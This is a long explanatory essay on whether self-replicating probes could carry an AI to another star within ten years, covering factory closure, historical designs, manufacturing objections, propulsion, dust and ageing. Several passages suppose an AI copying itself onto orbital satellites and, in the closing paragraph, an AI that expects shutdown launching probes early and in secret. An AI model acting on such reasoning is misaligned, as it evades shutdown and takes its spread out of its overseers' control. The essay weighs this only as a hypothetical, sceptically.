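imported parts per copy = (1 − c) × m

A 100-tonne factory with 96% closure needs 4 tonnes of imported parts for each copy. A stock of 40 tonnes is enough for ten copies, and then growth stops.

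Doubling uses up the stock quickly. If every factory makes one copy a year, there are eight factories after three years, and the parts run out during the fourth year, when there are 11. With 99% closure, the same 40 tonnes last until the sixth year, when there are 41 factories. With 99.9%, they last until the ninth year, when there are 401. Each tenfold cut in the shortfall allows only three or four more doublings.

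Near Earth, the need for imported parts hardly matters, because a supplier can send more. At 96% closure, growing from one factory to 1,000 takes about 4,000 tonnes of imported parts and yields almost 100,000 tonnes of new factories, or about 25 tonnes for each tonne launched. Around another star, a delivery from the Solar System would take decades, so the first probe and all its descendants would have to share the parts it brought.

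In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) thinks probes could spread between stars without full closure. They could make some parts, scavenge others, carry modular spares, and launch new probes only from mature sites. If each probe produced two or three more, there would be a million to a billion of them within a few million years. But if every probe needs even one part that no probe can make, a million probes need a million of those parts from home. The sites would therefore still have to reach full closure, though Ivliev's scheme gives them longer to do so.

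A percentage by mass can also be misleading, because a factory might make 96% of its own mass and still be unable to make a single chip. To close such a gap, designers have to add equipment that makes the missing part, and the factory must then be able to make that equipment too. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) proposes repeating this check until no gaps remain. Each round could make the seed heavier.

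### The main designs

In 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education held a ten-week summer study in California, the results of which Freitas and Gilbreath edited. Participants designed a 100-ton seed that would land on the Moon and grow into a factory able to copy itself.

According to Freitas and Merkle, the seed would unpack into a disc 120 metres across. Five paving robots would melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs, while mining robots dug a ring-shaped pit around it and hauled the soil inside. A chemical plant would separate the minerals and extract metals and other elements with hydrofluoric acid. Other machines would cast parts and cut them with lasers, and robots would assemble them. A roof of solar cells would supply 1.7 megawatts.

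The team aimed for 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, though the factory could still get some of its instructions from Earth. They removed exotic elements from the design until lunar soil could supply every remaining element, and included a 7-ton chip plant.

The seed would take a year to set up and then a year to make each copy. The team assumed this replication time and the seed's mass of a hundred tons rather than deriving them. A hundred tons was roughly the mass of four Apollo lunar modules, which NASA could plausibly launch, and many subsystems would have been hard to shrink further. Freitas and Gilbreath also mention a partly replicating factory, proposed in 1979, that could produce its own mass in metal products in less than six days, but simple metal goods are evidently much faster to make than a whole factory.

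*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) sketches a starship that could copy itself in other star systems. The design enlarges Daedalus, a British design for a fusion-powered starship, so that it could stop at its destination and put a 443-tonne seed on a moon of a giant planet. The seed would spend 500 years building a factory, which would then produce one new starship every 500 years. Each ship would have a mass of 560,000 tonnes without fuel, over 1,200 times that of the seed, and would need ten million tonnes of fusion fuel, which balloon-borne plants would extract from the giant planet's atmosphere.

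Freitas had no parts list for the seed, so he estimated its composition from everything American industry consumed between 1972 and 1976, leaving out items such as carbon black for tyres. Freitas and Merkle say the resulting inventory contains 84 chemical elements. Freitas's figure of 500 years is also very rough. If the seed doubled its mass every year, as in the lunar study, it would match the mass of the empty ship after a little over ten years, but no experiment supports either growth rate.

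In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) gave up full closure to design a probe that engineers could build soon. The probe, about 70 kilograms, mines asteroids with a robotic arm. It mixes metal powder with an organic binder to make a printable clay, prints mechanical parts from the clay, and bakes them solid. These parts make up about 47 kilograms. The other 23, including computers, sensors, solar cells and wiring, come from Earth, so closure is roughly 70%.

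The probe mostly copies its own mining and printing equipment. An ordinary probe without that equipment would weigh only about 25 kilograms, so each copy needs almost as much cargo from Earth as a complete ordinary probe. Launch costs break even only after about 17 copies. At 75% closure they would break even after seven, and at 90% after four. Borgue and Hein didn't estimate how long a copy takes, but thought such a probe could launch within ten years.

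The probe was designed to be small partly because the AI of 2020 could not run a large factory alone. AI has improved a lot since then and may soon be able to manage one, but the probe would still need imported electronics.

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, wants replicators to need fewer kinds of parts. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), he argues that every robot in a factory, from digger to assembler, is an arrangement of electronically controlled electric motors. A system that can print motors and electronics from local materials could therefore make all of these robots. He lists about two dozen materials, including iron, aluminium, nickel, tungsten, glass and silicone plastic. He suggests that replication would take a few years at most.

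Ellery replaces chips with vacuum tubes, the glass valves of early computers, because they need only a few materials. But tubes are bulky, and computers need many logic gates. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben note that even a modest processor has 2,200 and estimate that a modern computer has about 500 million. They would wire the tubes into small neural networks, each built for one task, instead of general-purpose computers. They have shown that a circuit with two artificial neurons can steer a desktop robot around obstacles.

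Such circuits might control a digger, but they could not run the AI in the ten-year claim. If a model with a trillion weights needed just one printed component per weight, and each component weighed a gram, the machine would weigh a million tonnes. A factory of this kind would have to run its AI on a few imported computers and direct its simpler machines by radio. Those computers would be fairly light, but the factory could not replace them when they wore out.

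Ellery's lunar factory also needs salt from Earth, because the Moon has very little sodium or chlorine. Ellery and Eiben treat this dependence as a safety device. If Earth stopped sending salt, the factory could no longer make silicone plastics, clear glass or some of the magnets in its motors, and it would stop replicating. They add that this safeguard would not work on Mars.

| Design | Mass of replicator | Closure | Time per copy |
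|---|---|---|---|
| NASA summer study, 1980 | 100 tons | 100% (goal) | 1 year (assumed) |
| Freitas, 1980 | 443-tonne seed | 100% (assumed) | 500 years for the factory, then 500 per ship |
| Borgue and Hein, 2020 | about 70 kg | about 70% | not estimated |
| Ellery, 2022 | not specified | 100% (goal) | a few years at most (assumed) |

Engineers have tested only pieces of these designs. By 2022, Ellery's group had printed a working electric motor, though people did some of the assembly. The group had also melted aluminium directly onto silicone plastic, but had not yet printed a vacuum tube. Borgue and Hein report that a company has printed an object from meteorite powder, and that the International Space Station has had a plastic printer since 2016.

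Researchers have also built robots that assemble copies of themselves, but from prefabricated modules. Freitas and Gilbreath give an extreme case in which a robot "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. Von Neumann warned that if the parts are too capable, assembling them no longer addresses the problem of how a machine can copy itself.

### A metallurgist's objections

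Peter Marinko, a metallurgist with a career in industrial process engineering, thinks designers of self-replicating probes have overlooked the hardest step, manufacturing. He says people who write about probes usually worry about propulsion or AI, and cover manufacturing in one sentence about mining local material and building a copy. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026), published on the website Centauri Dreams in July, lists the processes that this sentence leaves out.

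On Earth, processing plants concentrate ore by using gravity, water and air to separate useful minerals from waste rock. An asteroid has very little gravity and no liquid water or atmosphere. Magnetic and electrostatic separation could work in principle, but nobody has demonstrated them in microgravity on an industrial scale, and they work poorly on fine, clinging dust.

Readers replied that some asteroids consist largely of metallic iron and nickel, which need little concentrating, and that a spinning plant could supply artificial gravity. Ellery's method uses carbon monoxide, which reacts with nickel at about 55°C to form a gas. The gas leaves the rock behind and releases pure nickel when heated. Iron and cobalt behave similarly at higher temperatures and pressures.

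These are good answers for the common metals, but scarce elements are a harder problem. Borgue and Hein estimate that asteroids contain 0.1 to 0.35 parts per million of uranium and thorium, so a probe that needed nuclear fuel would have to process several tonnes of rock for each gram. Marinko's objection is weaker to begin with on the Moon, which has a sixth of Earth's gravity.

Smelting furnaces need heat-resistant linings, and making those linings requires a furnace. Marinko knows of no study that has worked through this loop in detail using only raw regolith, the loose rock and dust on the surface of a moon or asteroid. The factory also has to recover nearly all its chemical reagents, because it has no air or water to waste.

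A seed would bring its first furnace with it, and the factory would then have to make new linings faster than the old ones wear out. One reader suggested melting metal while it floats free in space, so that it touches no lining. Another recalled that a chemist who had worked on the problem thought it would take a decade or two to solve. Ellery would extract metals from their oxides in molten salt at 900 to 1,000°C, well below the melting point of iron. But one of his reactions for making silicon runs at 1,600°C, so he would still need very good linings.

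Nearly all electrical wire on Earth is insulated with plastic made from oil. Glass, mica and ceramics also insulate but are brittle and hard to apply to thin wire.

This objection has the best reply. Carbon-rich asteroids are about 3 to 5% organic material, according to one reader, and a factory could make methane from carbon and water, then use the methane to make plastics. Ellery prefers silicone plastics, which tolerate radiation well and need less carbon. Both methods require a fairly ordinary chemical plant.

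A modern chip plant uses tens of thousands of specialised inputs. Marinko writes that shrinking one to fit a 100-ton seed "may be the entire problem". A reader from the chip industry agreed that this was by far the biggest hurdle. The vacuum of space would help, since many chipmaking steps need a vacuum chamber on Earth, but the same reader thought space manufacturing would need a better process altogether.

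The NASA team included a chip plant in their seed, but designed it for the chips of 1980. One of ASML's current lithography machines weighs 165 tons, more than the entire seed. A replicator could make older kinds of chip, which are easier to produce and often survive radiation better, but it would need far more of them, and far more electricity, to run the same AI.

Marinko wrongly writes that the NASA study assumed 90 to 96% closure, with the rest coming from Earth. Freitas and Merkle attribute those figures to earlier studies and say that the NASA team aimed for 100%. That goal doesn't show that the design would work, because a goal of 100% on paper is weaker evidence than a demonstrated 90%.

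He asked his critics for a flowsheet, a plan that follows the material through every process from asteroid rock to finished machine parts. Ellery comes closest to providing one, setting out the reactions, many of their temperatures, and how the products of one could feed another. This makes a closed chemical cycle plausible. It leaves open the question Marinko cares about most, which is whether a plant light enough to launch could run all those reactions fast enough to copy itself before it wears out.

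One reader argued that a civilisation able to send such probes would already have solved all these problems. That may be a fair point about aliens with a million years to work on them, but it doesn't support a claim about what will happen within ten years.

### Living cells and molecular machines

Another reader pointed out that self-replicating systems already cover the Earth. They can even be tiny, since a bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram and makes all of its own parts without a furnace or a chip plant. Marinko himself agrees that physics doesn't forbid self-replicating probes.

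Cells have two limitations as a model for a probe. They need liquid water, a tolerable temperature and dissolved nutrients, which an asteroid lacks until somebody builds a heated tank there. They also mainly make more cells, along with materials such as wood and shell, and no known organism makes a rocket engine or a chip that can run an AI.

Several readers therefore suggested combining biology with machinery. Engineered bacteria and yeast could turn simple gases into plastics and other chemicals, replacing much of the chemical plant, while machines handled the metals. One reader imagined a partly living probe that could copy everything except its delicate electronics, so the electronics it carried would limit the number of copies. Biology would raise the probe's closure, but the last few percent it couldn't make would still stop its growth.

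AI could speed up this approach, because much of the work is design. AI models can already design proteins that do not occur in nature. A laboratory usually makes such a protein by inserting its gene into living cells, whose ribosomes then build it. In von Neumann's terms, the AI writes a new piece of the description and an existing organism acts as the constructor. A new protein may do one job very well, such as binding to a metal or speeding up a reaction, but designing an organism that turns asteroid rock into computers would be far harder.

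A more radical idea is the molecular assembler, a machine about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across that would build things molecule by molecule. Critics object that its "fingers" would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to place single atoms precisely, and the atoms would stick to them. Cells avoid the problem by using enzymes in a liquid, where molecules of the right shape come together. Ellery cites a molecule, demonstrated in 2017, that switches between two reaction sites when a proton is added or removed, and concludes that replication at this scale looks feasible. But that molecule only controls a reaction and does not copy itself, and Ellery leaves molecular assemblers out of his own design.

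The smallest proposed probes avoid most manufacturing because they do very little. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) describes a 2022 proposal for probes weighing as little as a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium. They would land on a world with liquid water, multiply, and glow in patterns that a telescope could detect. The probes would physically replicate around another star, but they would not carry an AI there. Ellery considers larger machines more feasible in the near future.

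### Errors that build up over generations

Each new factory needs a copy of the instructions, and copying errors could accumulate. The biologist Axel Kowald argued in 2015 that such errors would eventually stop self-replicating probes from working, which might explain why we see none in the Solar System.

Ellery answers that engineers can make such errors as rare as they like. The simplest method is to store every bit three times and use the majority value. If each copy has a small, independent chance p of being wrong, the majority is wrong with a probability of about 3p². Ellery and Eiben give one error in a million bits as typical for spacecraft communications, and voting would cut that to about three in a trillion. Tripling everything is wasteful, so they prefer codes that add a few check bits. The Hamming code, for example, adds three check bits to every four bits of data and can correct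 any single error among the seven. Engineers can also apply one code on top of another, though this takes more memory.

For a population of up to a million machines, Ellery and Eiben want an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per bit. At that rate, the trillion-parameter model that took 1.6 × 10¹³ bits to transmit would pick up one wrong bit in about every 60 copies. Ellery calculates that if every machine makes two offspring per generation, there would be 424 billion machines after 24 generations. By then, the model would have collected an average of 0.4 wrong bits along any one line of descent. Kowald's argument therefore looks weak when applied to the instructions.

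Ellery and Eiben are less confident about control, and worry that errors which do not break a machine could let it evolve in ways its makers never intended. They concede that their codes have "slowed evolution rather than halted it", and say partial control may be worse than none because it gives an illusion of safety. As a backup, they suggest a counter that stops replication after a fixed number of generations, much as many human cells can divide only a limited number of times.

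Error-correcting codes protect a factory's instructions but not its machinery. A worn cutting tool makes slightly inaccurate parts, and a machine built from those parts may make worse ones. In 2025, Ellery proposed controlling these errors through precise measurement and calibration. This can work without a reference object from Earth, because a factory can check lengths against the wavelength of laser light, which is the same everywhere. But the factory then has to make good lasers and sensors, which are among the parts that Borgue and Hein would bring from Earth.

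### Data centres in orbit

Companies have begun planning to put AI hardware in space on a very large scale, which may look like the start of an AI spreading off Earth. Ivliev summarises their announcements up to June 2026. That month SpaceX unveiled AI1, a satellite with solar panels about 70 metres across and an average of 120 kilowatts for computing, enough to run roughly 120 AI chips at 1,000 watts each. SpaceX planned to seek permission for up to a million of these satellites. Google has a similar project called Suncatcher, and Amazon, Blue Origin and others also have such plans.

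SpaceX says it aims to add about a gigawatt of computing a year by the end of 2027, and a terawatt a year within several years after that. The first goal would take about 8,300 AI1 satellites a year, and the second would take over eight million a year, or far larger satellites. Ivliev treats these numbers as commercial ambitions that still depend on chip supply, launch rates, regulators and cost.

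None of this hardware copies itself. Factories on Earth make every satellite, so closure in orbit is zero. The chips are to come from Terafab, a plant in Austin, Texas, that SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced in March 2026. The companies plan to send about 80% of its output into orbit. An AI could copy itself onto these satellites, but the computing capacity in orbit would grow only as fast as people on Earth built and launched more satellites. If the launches stopped, the AI in orbit would slowly run out of working chips.

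SpaceX's long-range plans come closer to replication. They include making solar panels and radiators on the Moon and using an electromagnetic launcher to send AI satellites into deep space. Because panels and radiators are large and fairly simple, making them there could greatly reduce the mass launched from Earth. But a plant that makes solar panels is a replicator only if it can also make another such plant, and the plans Ivliev describes do not include making chips on the Moon.

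A defender of the ten-year claim could still take encouragement from these plans. To make solar panels on the Moon, a company would have to mine the soil, refine silicon and keep machines running in the dust, all of which the NASA seed must also do. The company would have a commercial reason to solve these problems, and because the Moon is close to Earth, it could import whatever it couldn't make. Lunar industry might then raise its closure gradually over many years, without a complete seed at the start.

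A probe needs the complete seed. On the NASA schedule, with a year to set up and a year per copy, testing whether a copy of a copy can still make a working copy takes four years. For a tested design to leave within the claim's ten years, the first complete seed would have to land by about year six. An AI could save those four years by launching an untested seed and sending corrections by radio, which would fix a mistake in the instructions but couldn't supply a missing part.

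## The energy and time needed to reach another star

A working seed factory would still need a spacecraft to carry it to another star. The least energy the launch can take is the probe's kinetic energy at cruising speed:

E = ½ × m × v²

Here m is the probe's mass and v is its speed. Ivliev considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light, or 3,000 kilometres per second. Reaching that speed takes 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, or 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a large power station produces in about half a day. A 500-tonne probe, roughly what a seed like the one Freitas designed in 1980 would require, needs about 2.3 × 10²⁰ joules to reach 10% of light speed. That is four to five months of the world's present energy use, or about two years of its electricity.

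### Launching the probe

A rocket that carries all its own fuel is extremely wasteful, which is why Freitas's starship needed ten million tonnes of fuel. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) instead proposes a launcher that stays behind and throws the probe. It assumes that half of the launcher's energy reaches the probe, so launching the 500-tonne probe would take about as much energy as the world uses in nine months.

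They mainly have in mind a coilgun, a long row of electromagnets that pull the probe forward without touching it. In Muehlhauser's interview *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, Sandberg says such launchers "look feasible but cumbersome". Even at 40,000 times Earth's gravity, a probe would need a barrel 1.2 million kilometres long, about three times the distance to the Moon, to reach 10% of light speed. A factory that couldn't survive such acceleration would need a longer barrel.

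Sandberg thinks lasers are more promising. A laser needs no barrel, but light is an inefficient way to push anything much slower than itself. A perfect mirror that starts from rest converts a share of the beam's energy into motion roughly equal to its final speed divided by the speed of light. Reaching 10% of light speed would waste about 90% of the beam's energy, so accelerating the 500-tonne probe would take as much energy as the world uses in nearly four years, not counting losses in the laser.

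### Travel times

The trip to Proxima Centauri takes 420 years at 1% of light speed and 42 years at 10%. Ivliev estimates that a probe would need about ten million years to cross the galactic disk at 1% and one million at 10%.

Those figures leave out stops. If probes advance in hops of 10 light-years at 10% of light speed, and each stop takes the thousand years Freitas allowed for building a factory and then a ship, crossing the galaxy would take about 11 million years. The probes would be in flight for only a tenth of that time. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an older estimate of 50 million to a billion years for settling the whole disk. All of these times are short compared with the galaxy's age of about ten billion years, which is why self-replicating probes matter to arguments about aliens. In those arguments, an expansion that takes millions of years counts as fast.

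### Why stopping is harder than starting

A probe that has to build something must stop when it arrives. No launcher is waiting there to catch it, so the simplest way to stop is to carry a rocket. The launcher then has to accelerate the rocket and its fuel as well as the seed. The launch mass follows from the rocket equation, in a form that allows for relativity:

launch mass = final mass × e^(artanh(v/c) / u)

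Here e is about 2.72, v is the speed the probe has to lose, c is the speed of light, and u is the speed of the rocket's exhaust as a fraction of c. Well below the speed of light, artanh(v/c) is almost equal to v/c, so each time v rises by the exhaust speed, the launch mass grows about 2.72-fold.

Chemical rockets are wholly impractical for stopping at another star. Their exhaust leaves at about 4.5 kilometres per second, so carrying enough fuel to stop from even 1% of light speed would multiply the launch mass by a number with 290 digits.

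Armstrong and Sandberg consider engines that nobody has built, with exhaust speeds of 4.0% of light speed for nuclear fission, 8.4% for fusion and 57% for antimatter. Their self-replicating machine has a mass of only 30 grams. Stopping it from 50% of light speed would take a fission rocket with a launch mass of about 31 tonnes. Stopping it from 80% would take a fusion rocket of about 14 tonnes, and stopping it from 99% would take an antimatter rocket of 3.2 kilograms.

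These masses grow in proportion to the replicator's mass. In the fission case, the launch mass is about a million times the final mass, so a 500-tonne replicator would need a launch mass of about half a billion tonnes. The kinetic energy of that launch mass would equal more than ten million years of the world's present energy use.

The same 500-tonne replicator is much easier to stop if it travels more slowly. The table uses Armstrong and Sandberg's exhaust speeds.

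| Cruising speed | Time to Proxima | Launch mass with fission rocket | Launch mass with fusion rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of light speed | 420 years | 640 tonnes | 560 tonnes |
| 10% | 42 years | 6,300 tonnes | 1,600 tonnes |
| 20% | 21 years | 83,000 tonnes | 5,500 tonnes |
| 50% | 8.4 years | 520 million tonnes | 340,000 tonnes |

Launching the fission version at 10% of light speed, with a launcher that wastes half its energy, would take about nine years of present world energy use. The fusion version would take about two and a half. If full automation from the first day had multiplied electricity generation 16 to 64 times by the ten-year deadline, generating the energy for the fission version would take between ten months and three years. In the most favourable case, energy alone wouldn't rule out a launch soon after the deadline, but the million-kilometre launcher would still have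 to be built.

Sandberg told Muehlhauser that making a rocket half as efficient squares the ratio of launch mass to final mass. If the fission rocket's exhaust speed were 2% of light speed instead of 4%, stopping 30 grams from half light speed would take about 32 million tonnes. By contrast, fusion exhaust in Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) travels at 11.9% of light speed, which would cut the 14 tonnes in the 2013 paper to about 300 kilograms. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that their claim to be conservative may be weakest for the fission rocket, which they assume, "somewhat arbitrarily", to be 90% efficient.

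### Dismantling Mercury for energy

Armstrong and Sandberg mainly wanted to show that a civilisation like ours could send probes to millions or even billions of other galaxies, not just to nearby stars. If so, aliens in those galaxies could have reached us long ago, which sharpens Fermi's paradox.

They use exploratory engineering, which means designing with technology that known physics allows but nobody can build yet. To separate plausible designs from merely possible ones, they assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that any task that can be performed can be automated.

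The premise about nature supports the 30-gram replicator. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and an acorn grows into a tree that makes more acorns. A replicator on an asteroid would have a harder time than an acorn in soil, so Armstrong and Sandberg imagine legs like a centipede's, roots that draw minerals out of rock, and tools such as lasers. The 30 grams include a few for the AI and its blueprints.

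This goes beyond what the premise supports. Tiny seeds, roots and legs all exist in nature, but no organism combines them into something that lives on bare rock in a vacuum and builds rockets. The 500-tonne figure, which the paper treats as an upper limit, comes from Freitas's rough estimate, and a real seed could be heavier.

The premise about automation lets them plan on an enormous scale. They would take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, in these steps:

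1. Machines on Mercury build one square kilometre of solar panels.
2. A tenth of the power throws material off the planet, at about nine megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into processing, or is lost.
3. Half of the material becomes collectors, which take five years to make and put into orbit. They turn a third of the sunlight they catch into useful power and beam it back to Mercury.
4. The extra power lifts more material, which becomes more collectors.

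Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four. The process is this fast because lifting material off the planet takes little energy. On their assumptions, the first square kilometre of solar panels would, in five years, power the removal of enough material to build about 670 square kilometres of collectors. Six rounds of growth at that rate would produce more than enough collectors to surround the Sun.

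However, the calculation covers energy but not the mining and refining machines, which would have to multiply just as fast. Binder's automated economy, doubling about once a year, would grow only 32-fold in five years. Going from one square kilometre to the full swarm takes about 55 doublings, so at one a year this would take 55 years instead of 31. This is consistent with Armstrong and Sandberg's claim that the details hardly matter as long as the feedback works. The bigger uncertainty is whether a complete mining and manufacturing industry can run and copy itself on Mercury at all.

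"Eternity in Six Hours" takes its title from the time a finished Dyson swarm would need to collect the energy for the launches. In the fusion case, two 15-tonne probes travel to each of 760 million galaxies at 80% of light speed. Allowing for losses in the swarm and the launcher, launching them would take six hours of the Sun's entire output. The fission case would take only half an hour because the probes are slower and can reach fewer galaxies.

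These results all depend on the replicator weighing only 30 grams. For 500-tonne replicators, Armstrong and Sandberg find that the launches would take 11,400 years with fusion and 938 years with fission. They correctly call these times insignificant on a cosmic scale, which is enough for an argument about why we see no aliens. But with delays this long, a claim about the next ten years would be false.

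Armstrong and Sandberg expect self-replicating machines and AI to be available "over the next few millennia", and say a civilisation with the necessary technology could begin the project within decades. AI has arrived much sooner than that wording suggests, but nobody has yet built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock. They add that showing a device is physically possible is easy, but estimating when anyone could build it is "a far more subtle task". A defender of the ten-year claim can therefore cite them for the view that physics allows interstellar expansion, but not for the date.

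### Braking without a rocket

A probe could avoid the rocket equation by braking against the thin gas between the stars. A magnetic sail is a large superconducting loop whose magnetic field deflects charged particles, which slows the probe. Sandberg cites a calculation by Dana Andrews and Robert Zubrin that implies such a sail could slow a probe from 99% of light speed to ordinary interplanetary speeds in about two centuries.

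A magnetic sail that takes two centuries to brake a probe from 99% of light speed would be useful for crossing the galaxy, but the probe would overshoot Proxima by a long way. Braking from lower speeds takes less distance. A probe that slows steadily from 10% of light speed over 50 years covers only 2.5 light-years. A magnetic sail could therefore save most of the fuel on a slower trip, though its drag weakens as the probe slows down, and a small rocket would probably have to finish the braking. The sail also needs a power supply that works after decades in space.

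Sandberg and his colleagues have also considered splitting the probe in two. One part would fly ahead and shine an intense laser back at the other to slow it down. Sandberg doesn't expect such ideas to improve the overall result by many orders of magnitude.

The easiest way to reduce the propellant needed for stopping is to travel slowly. Ion engines, which many spacecraft already use, expel propellant at roughly 30 kilometres per second. A probe using one to lose 50 kilometres per second would need a launch mass only about five times its final mass. But at that speed it would take around 25,000 years to reach Proxima, and its engine would have to start after all that time.

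### Dust and gas along the way

At these speeds a speck of dust can destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a probe that can survive a grenade blast of about 800 kilojoules. A grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram carries that much energy at 99% of light speed. At 10%, the grain would have to be about 1,200 times heavier, or roughly a tenth of a millimetre across.

Their solution is to send spares. To expect one probe to arrive, the sender must launch about this many:

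R = e^(d × A × ρ)

Here d is the distance, A the area of the probe's front and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit volume. If each probe's front is one square centimetre, the most distant galaxies considered need about 31 probes each, rounded up to 40.

Sandberg told Muehlhauser that dust can be a few million times denser inside the galaxy than outside, which cuts the distance one such probe can safely travel to about a thousand parsecs, or 3,300 light-years. That is still ample for a narrow probe going to a nearby star. The safe distance shrinks as the front area grows, so a large seed is at greater risk. At 99% of light speed, an unshielded probe with a front of one square metre, 10,000 times larger than the narrow probe's, could be expected to travel only a third of a light-year between dangerous hits.

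The danger from dust at 10% of light speed depends on how much of it is in large grains. Sandberg's 2018 paper gives the total density of interstellar dust as about 6.2 × 10⁻²⁴ kilograms per cubic metre. On the way to Proxima, each square metre of the probe's front would sweep up only a quarter of a milligram. If all of that dust were in grains a tenth of a millimetre across, each square metre would take about 140 impacts, each with roughly the energy of a grenade blast. Typical grains are more than a million times lighter and would slowly wear away a shield instead. Nobody has measured the number of larger grains well, and Sandberg ranks this as the most urgent subject for further research.

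Interstellar gas is a problem mainly for very fast probes. By Sandberg's formula, protons hitting the front of a probe deliver about 46,000 watts per square metre at 87% of light speed, but about 14 watts per square metre at 10%. Slower travel makes collisions, heating and stopping much easier to handle, but gives the machinery more time to decay.

### Ageing over centuries

Marinko's last objection to self-replicating probes is that they would wear out in transit. He imagines a voyage of tens of thousands of years, during which radiation damages materials and makes them brittle. Atoms slowly migrate through solder joints and thin films, metal surfaces can weld together in a vacuum, and tin and zinc grow fine whiskers that can short-circuit electronics. A probe could carry repair equipment, but the equipment would age too. People have no experience of machines working in space for much more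 than 50 years.

The best evidence comes from Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977 and which reached one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026. According to The Watchers' *Right about now, Voyager 1 is crossing a line* (2026), its plutonium generator loses about 4 watts a year, and engineers have switched off all but two of its science instruments. IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* reports that the spacecraft stopped sending usable data four days before reaching that distance. Its carrier signal still reached Earth, so the radio and the computer that points its antenna were apparently working.

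Marinko's readers suggested shielding the probe from radiation with ice, or using older, hardier chips. But electronics also deteriorate with age. A reader who follows the repair of old computers pointed out that even on Earth, capacitors dry out, plastics shatter and memory chips lose their contents within 20 or 30 years.

The seriousness of this problem depends on the probe's speed. At 10% of light speed, the trip would take 42 years, which is less than Voyager's working life so far. If chips failed at the 2% a year seen in the Titan supercomputer, about 43% would still work on arrival. At 1% of light speed, the trip would take 420 years and 0.02% would still work. Chips that stay switched off should last longer, but no test has run for centuries. A plutonium generator would also have less than 4% of its heat left after 420 years.

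Armstrong and Sandberg assume that ageing is manageable because the contents of an interstellar probe would have to stay inert for a long time anyway, and could then probably stay inert for the longer flight to another galaxy. That may be true of stored data, but a factory has motors, seals and furnaces that must work again after the flight. Voyager carries no factory, so it offers little evidence about whether they would.

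### Interstellar probes in 2026

No spacecraft has come close to 1% of light speed. The fastest, NASA's Parker Solar Probe, reached 430,000 miles per hour (192 kilometres per second) in December 2024 (Shayotovich, *This Is The Fastest Speed Ever Recorded For A Man-Made Object*, 2026) and matched that speed on 8 June 2026 (Werner, *This Is The Fastest Object Ever Built By Man*, 2026). This speed is 0.064% of light speed, and the probe gains it by falling towards the Sun and loses it again on the way out.

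Voyager 1 is leaving the solar system at 17 kilometres per second, a speed at which it takes more than 17,000 years to cover each light-year. In about 40,000 years it will pass within about 1.7 light-years of the star Gliese 445, according to The Vanguard USA's *Voyager 1 Set to Reach One Light-Day From Earth on Nov. 18* (2026).

The best-known plan for a faster trip is Breakthrough Starshot, which Yuri Milner announced in 2016 with a pledge of $100 million. A laser array on the ground would push tiny probes with a 100-gigawatt beam for about ten minutes, sending them past Alpha Centauri, the star system that includes Proxima, at 20% of light speed. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* reports that most of the money never appeared and that the project is on hold. At today's price of about $100 per watt, the lasers would cost $10 trillion. Kelvin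 Long, an engineer who worked on the project, says the price has to fall to between one and five cents per watt, and estimates that a launch is 30 or 40 years away.

James Benford, who led Starshot's sail team for several years, disputes that the project failed. In *Starshot is a Success Part I* (Benford, 2026), he writes that it paused in 2024 and that its first phase met its goal of looking for obstacles that would make the idea impossible. He says the team found credible solutions to the major obstacles, but these are still concepts that need experiments.

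Some of that experimental work has begun. *Скорость света на 20%*, a July 2026 report on a Russian technology site, describes a prototype sail film that weighs less than a gram per square metre, reflects more than half of the laser light and absorbs less than 4%. At 4% absorption, a 100-gigawatt beam would put 4 gigawatts of heat into a few square metres of film, and the film's makers still plan to improve its heat resistance. Universe Today's *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions* reports that engineers unfolded small sails released from the International Space Station, though they didn't push them with a laser. As of August 2026, nobody had built the full-scale laser, sail or communications system, according to Space Daily's *The nearest star system sits 4.2 light-years away* (2026).

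Even if Starshot succeeded completely, it would be of little use to a replicator. Its probes would weigh about as much as a paperclip, far less than Armstrong and Sandberg's 30 grams, and would have no way to stop.

A much slower mission may leave first. The nonprofit Fermi Explorer Mission announced on 1 September 2026 that it would launch a small probe towards Alpha Centauri by the end of 2029. Space.com's *Nonprofit wants to launch 80,000-year mission to Alpha Centauri in 2029* puts the cost at under $15 million. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Humanity could start an 80,000-year journey to Alpha Centauri in 2029*, an AI-assisted research system helped find the route. The probe would swing close to the Sun repeatedly, firing a solar-powered electric engine each time, and then coast at about 24 kilometres per second. After 73,000 to 80,000 years it would pass the system's two main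 stars at 2,600 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. The astronomer Phil Plait is sceptical, and in *NASA has launched five interstellar missions* points to the craft already leaving the Solar System.

Fermi Explorer shows that a probe can leave for another star within ten years, if it doesn't have to arrive soon or do anything when it gets there. In his 2018 paper, Sandberg shows that waiting for a faster ship leads to an earlier arrival whenever the wait is shorter than the travel time saved. A ship travelling at 1% of light speed could leave more than 70,000 years after the Fermi Explorer probe and still arrive first.

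The same rule applies to an AI that wants to spread quickly. If the best probe it could launch at the ten-year deadline flew at 1% of light speed, it could spend up to 378 more years developing one that flies at 10% and still reach Proxima sooner. While its industry was growing, it would usually do better to keep building. Sandberg notes that the weaker side in a race may be an exception, preferring to launch early and in secret. An AI that expected people to shut it down might do the same, but it would have to use whatever seed and engine it had at the time.

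## How the argument is used against claims of rapid AI expansion

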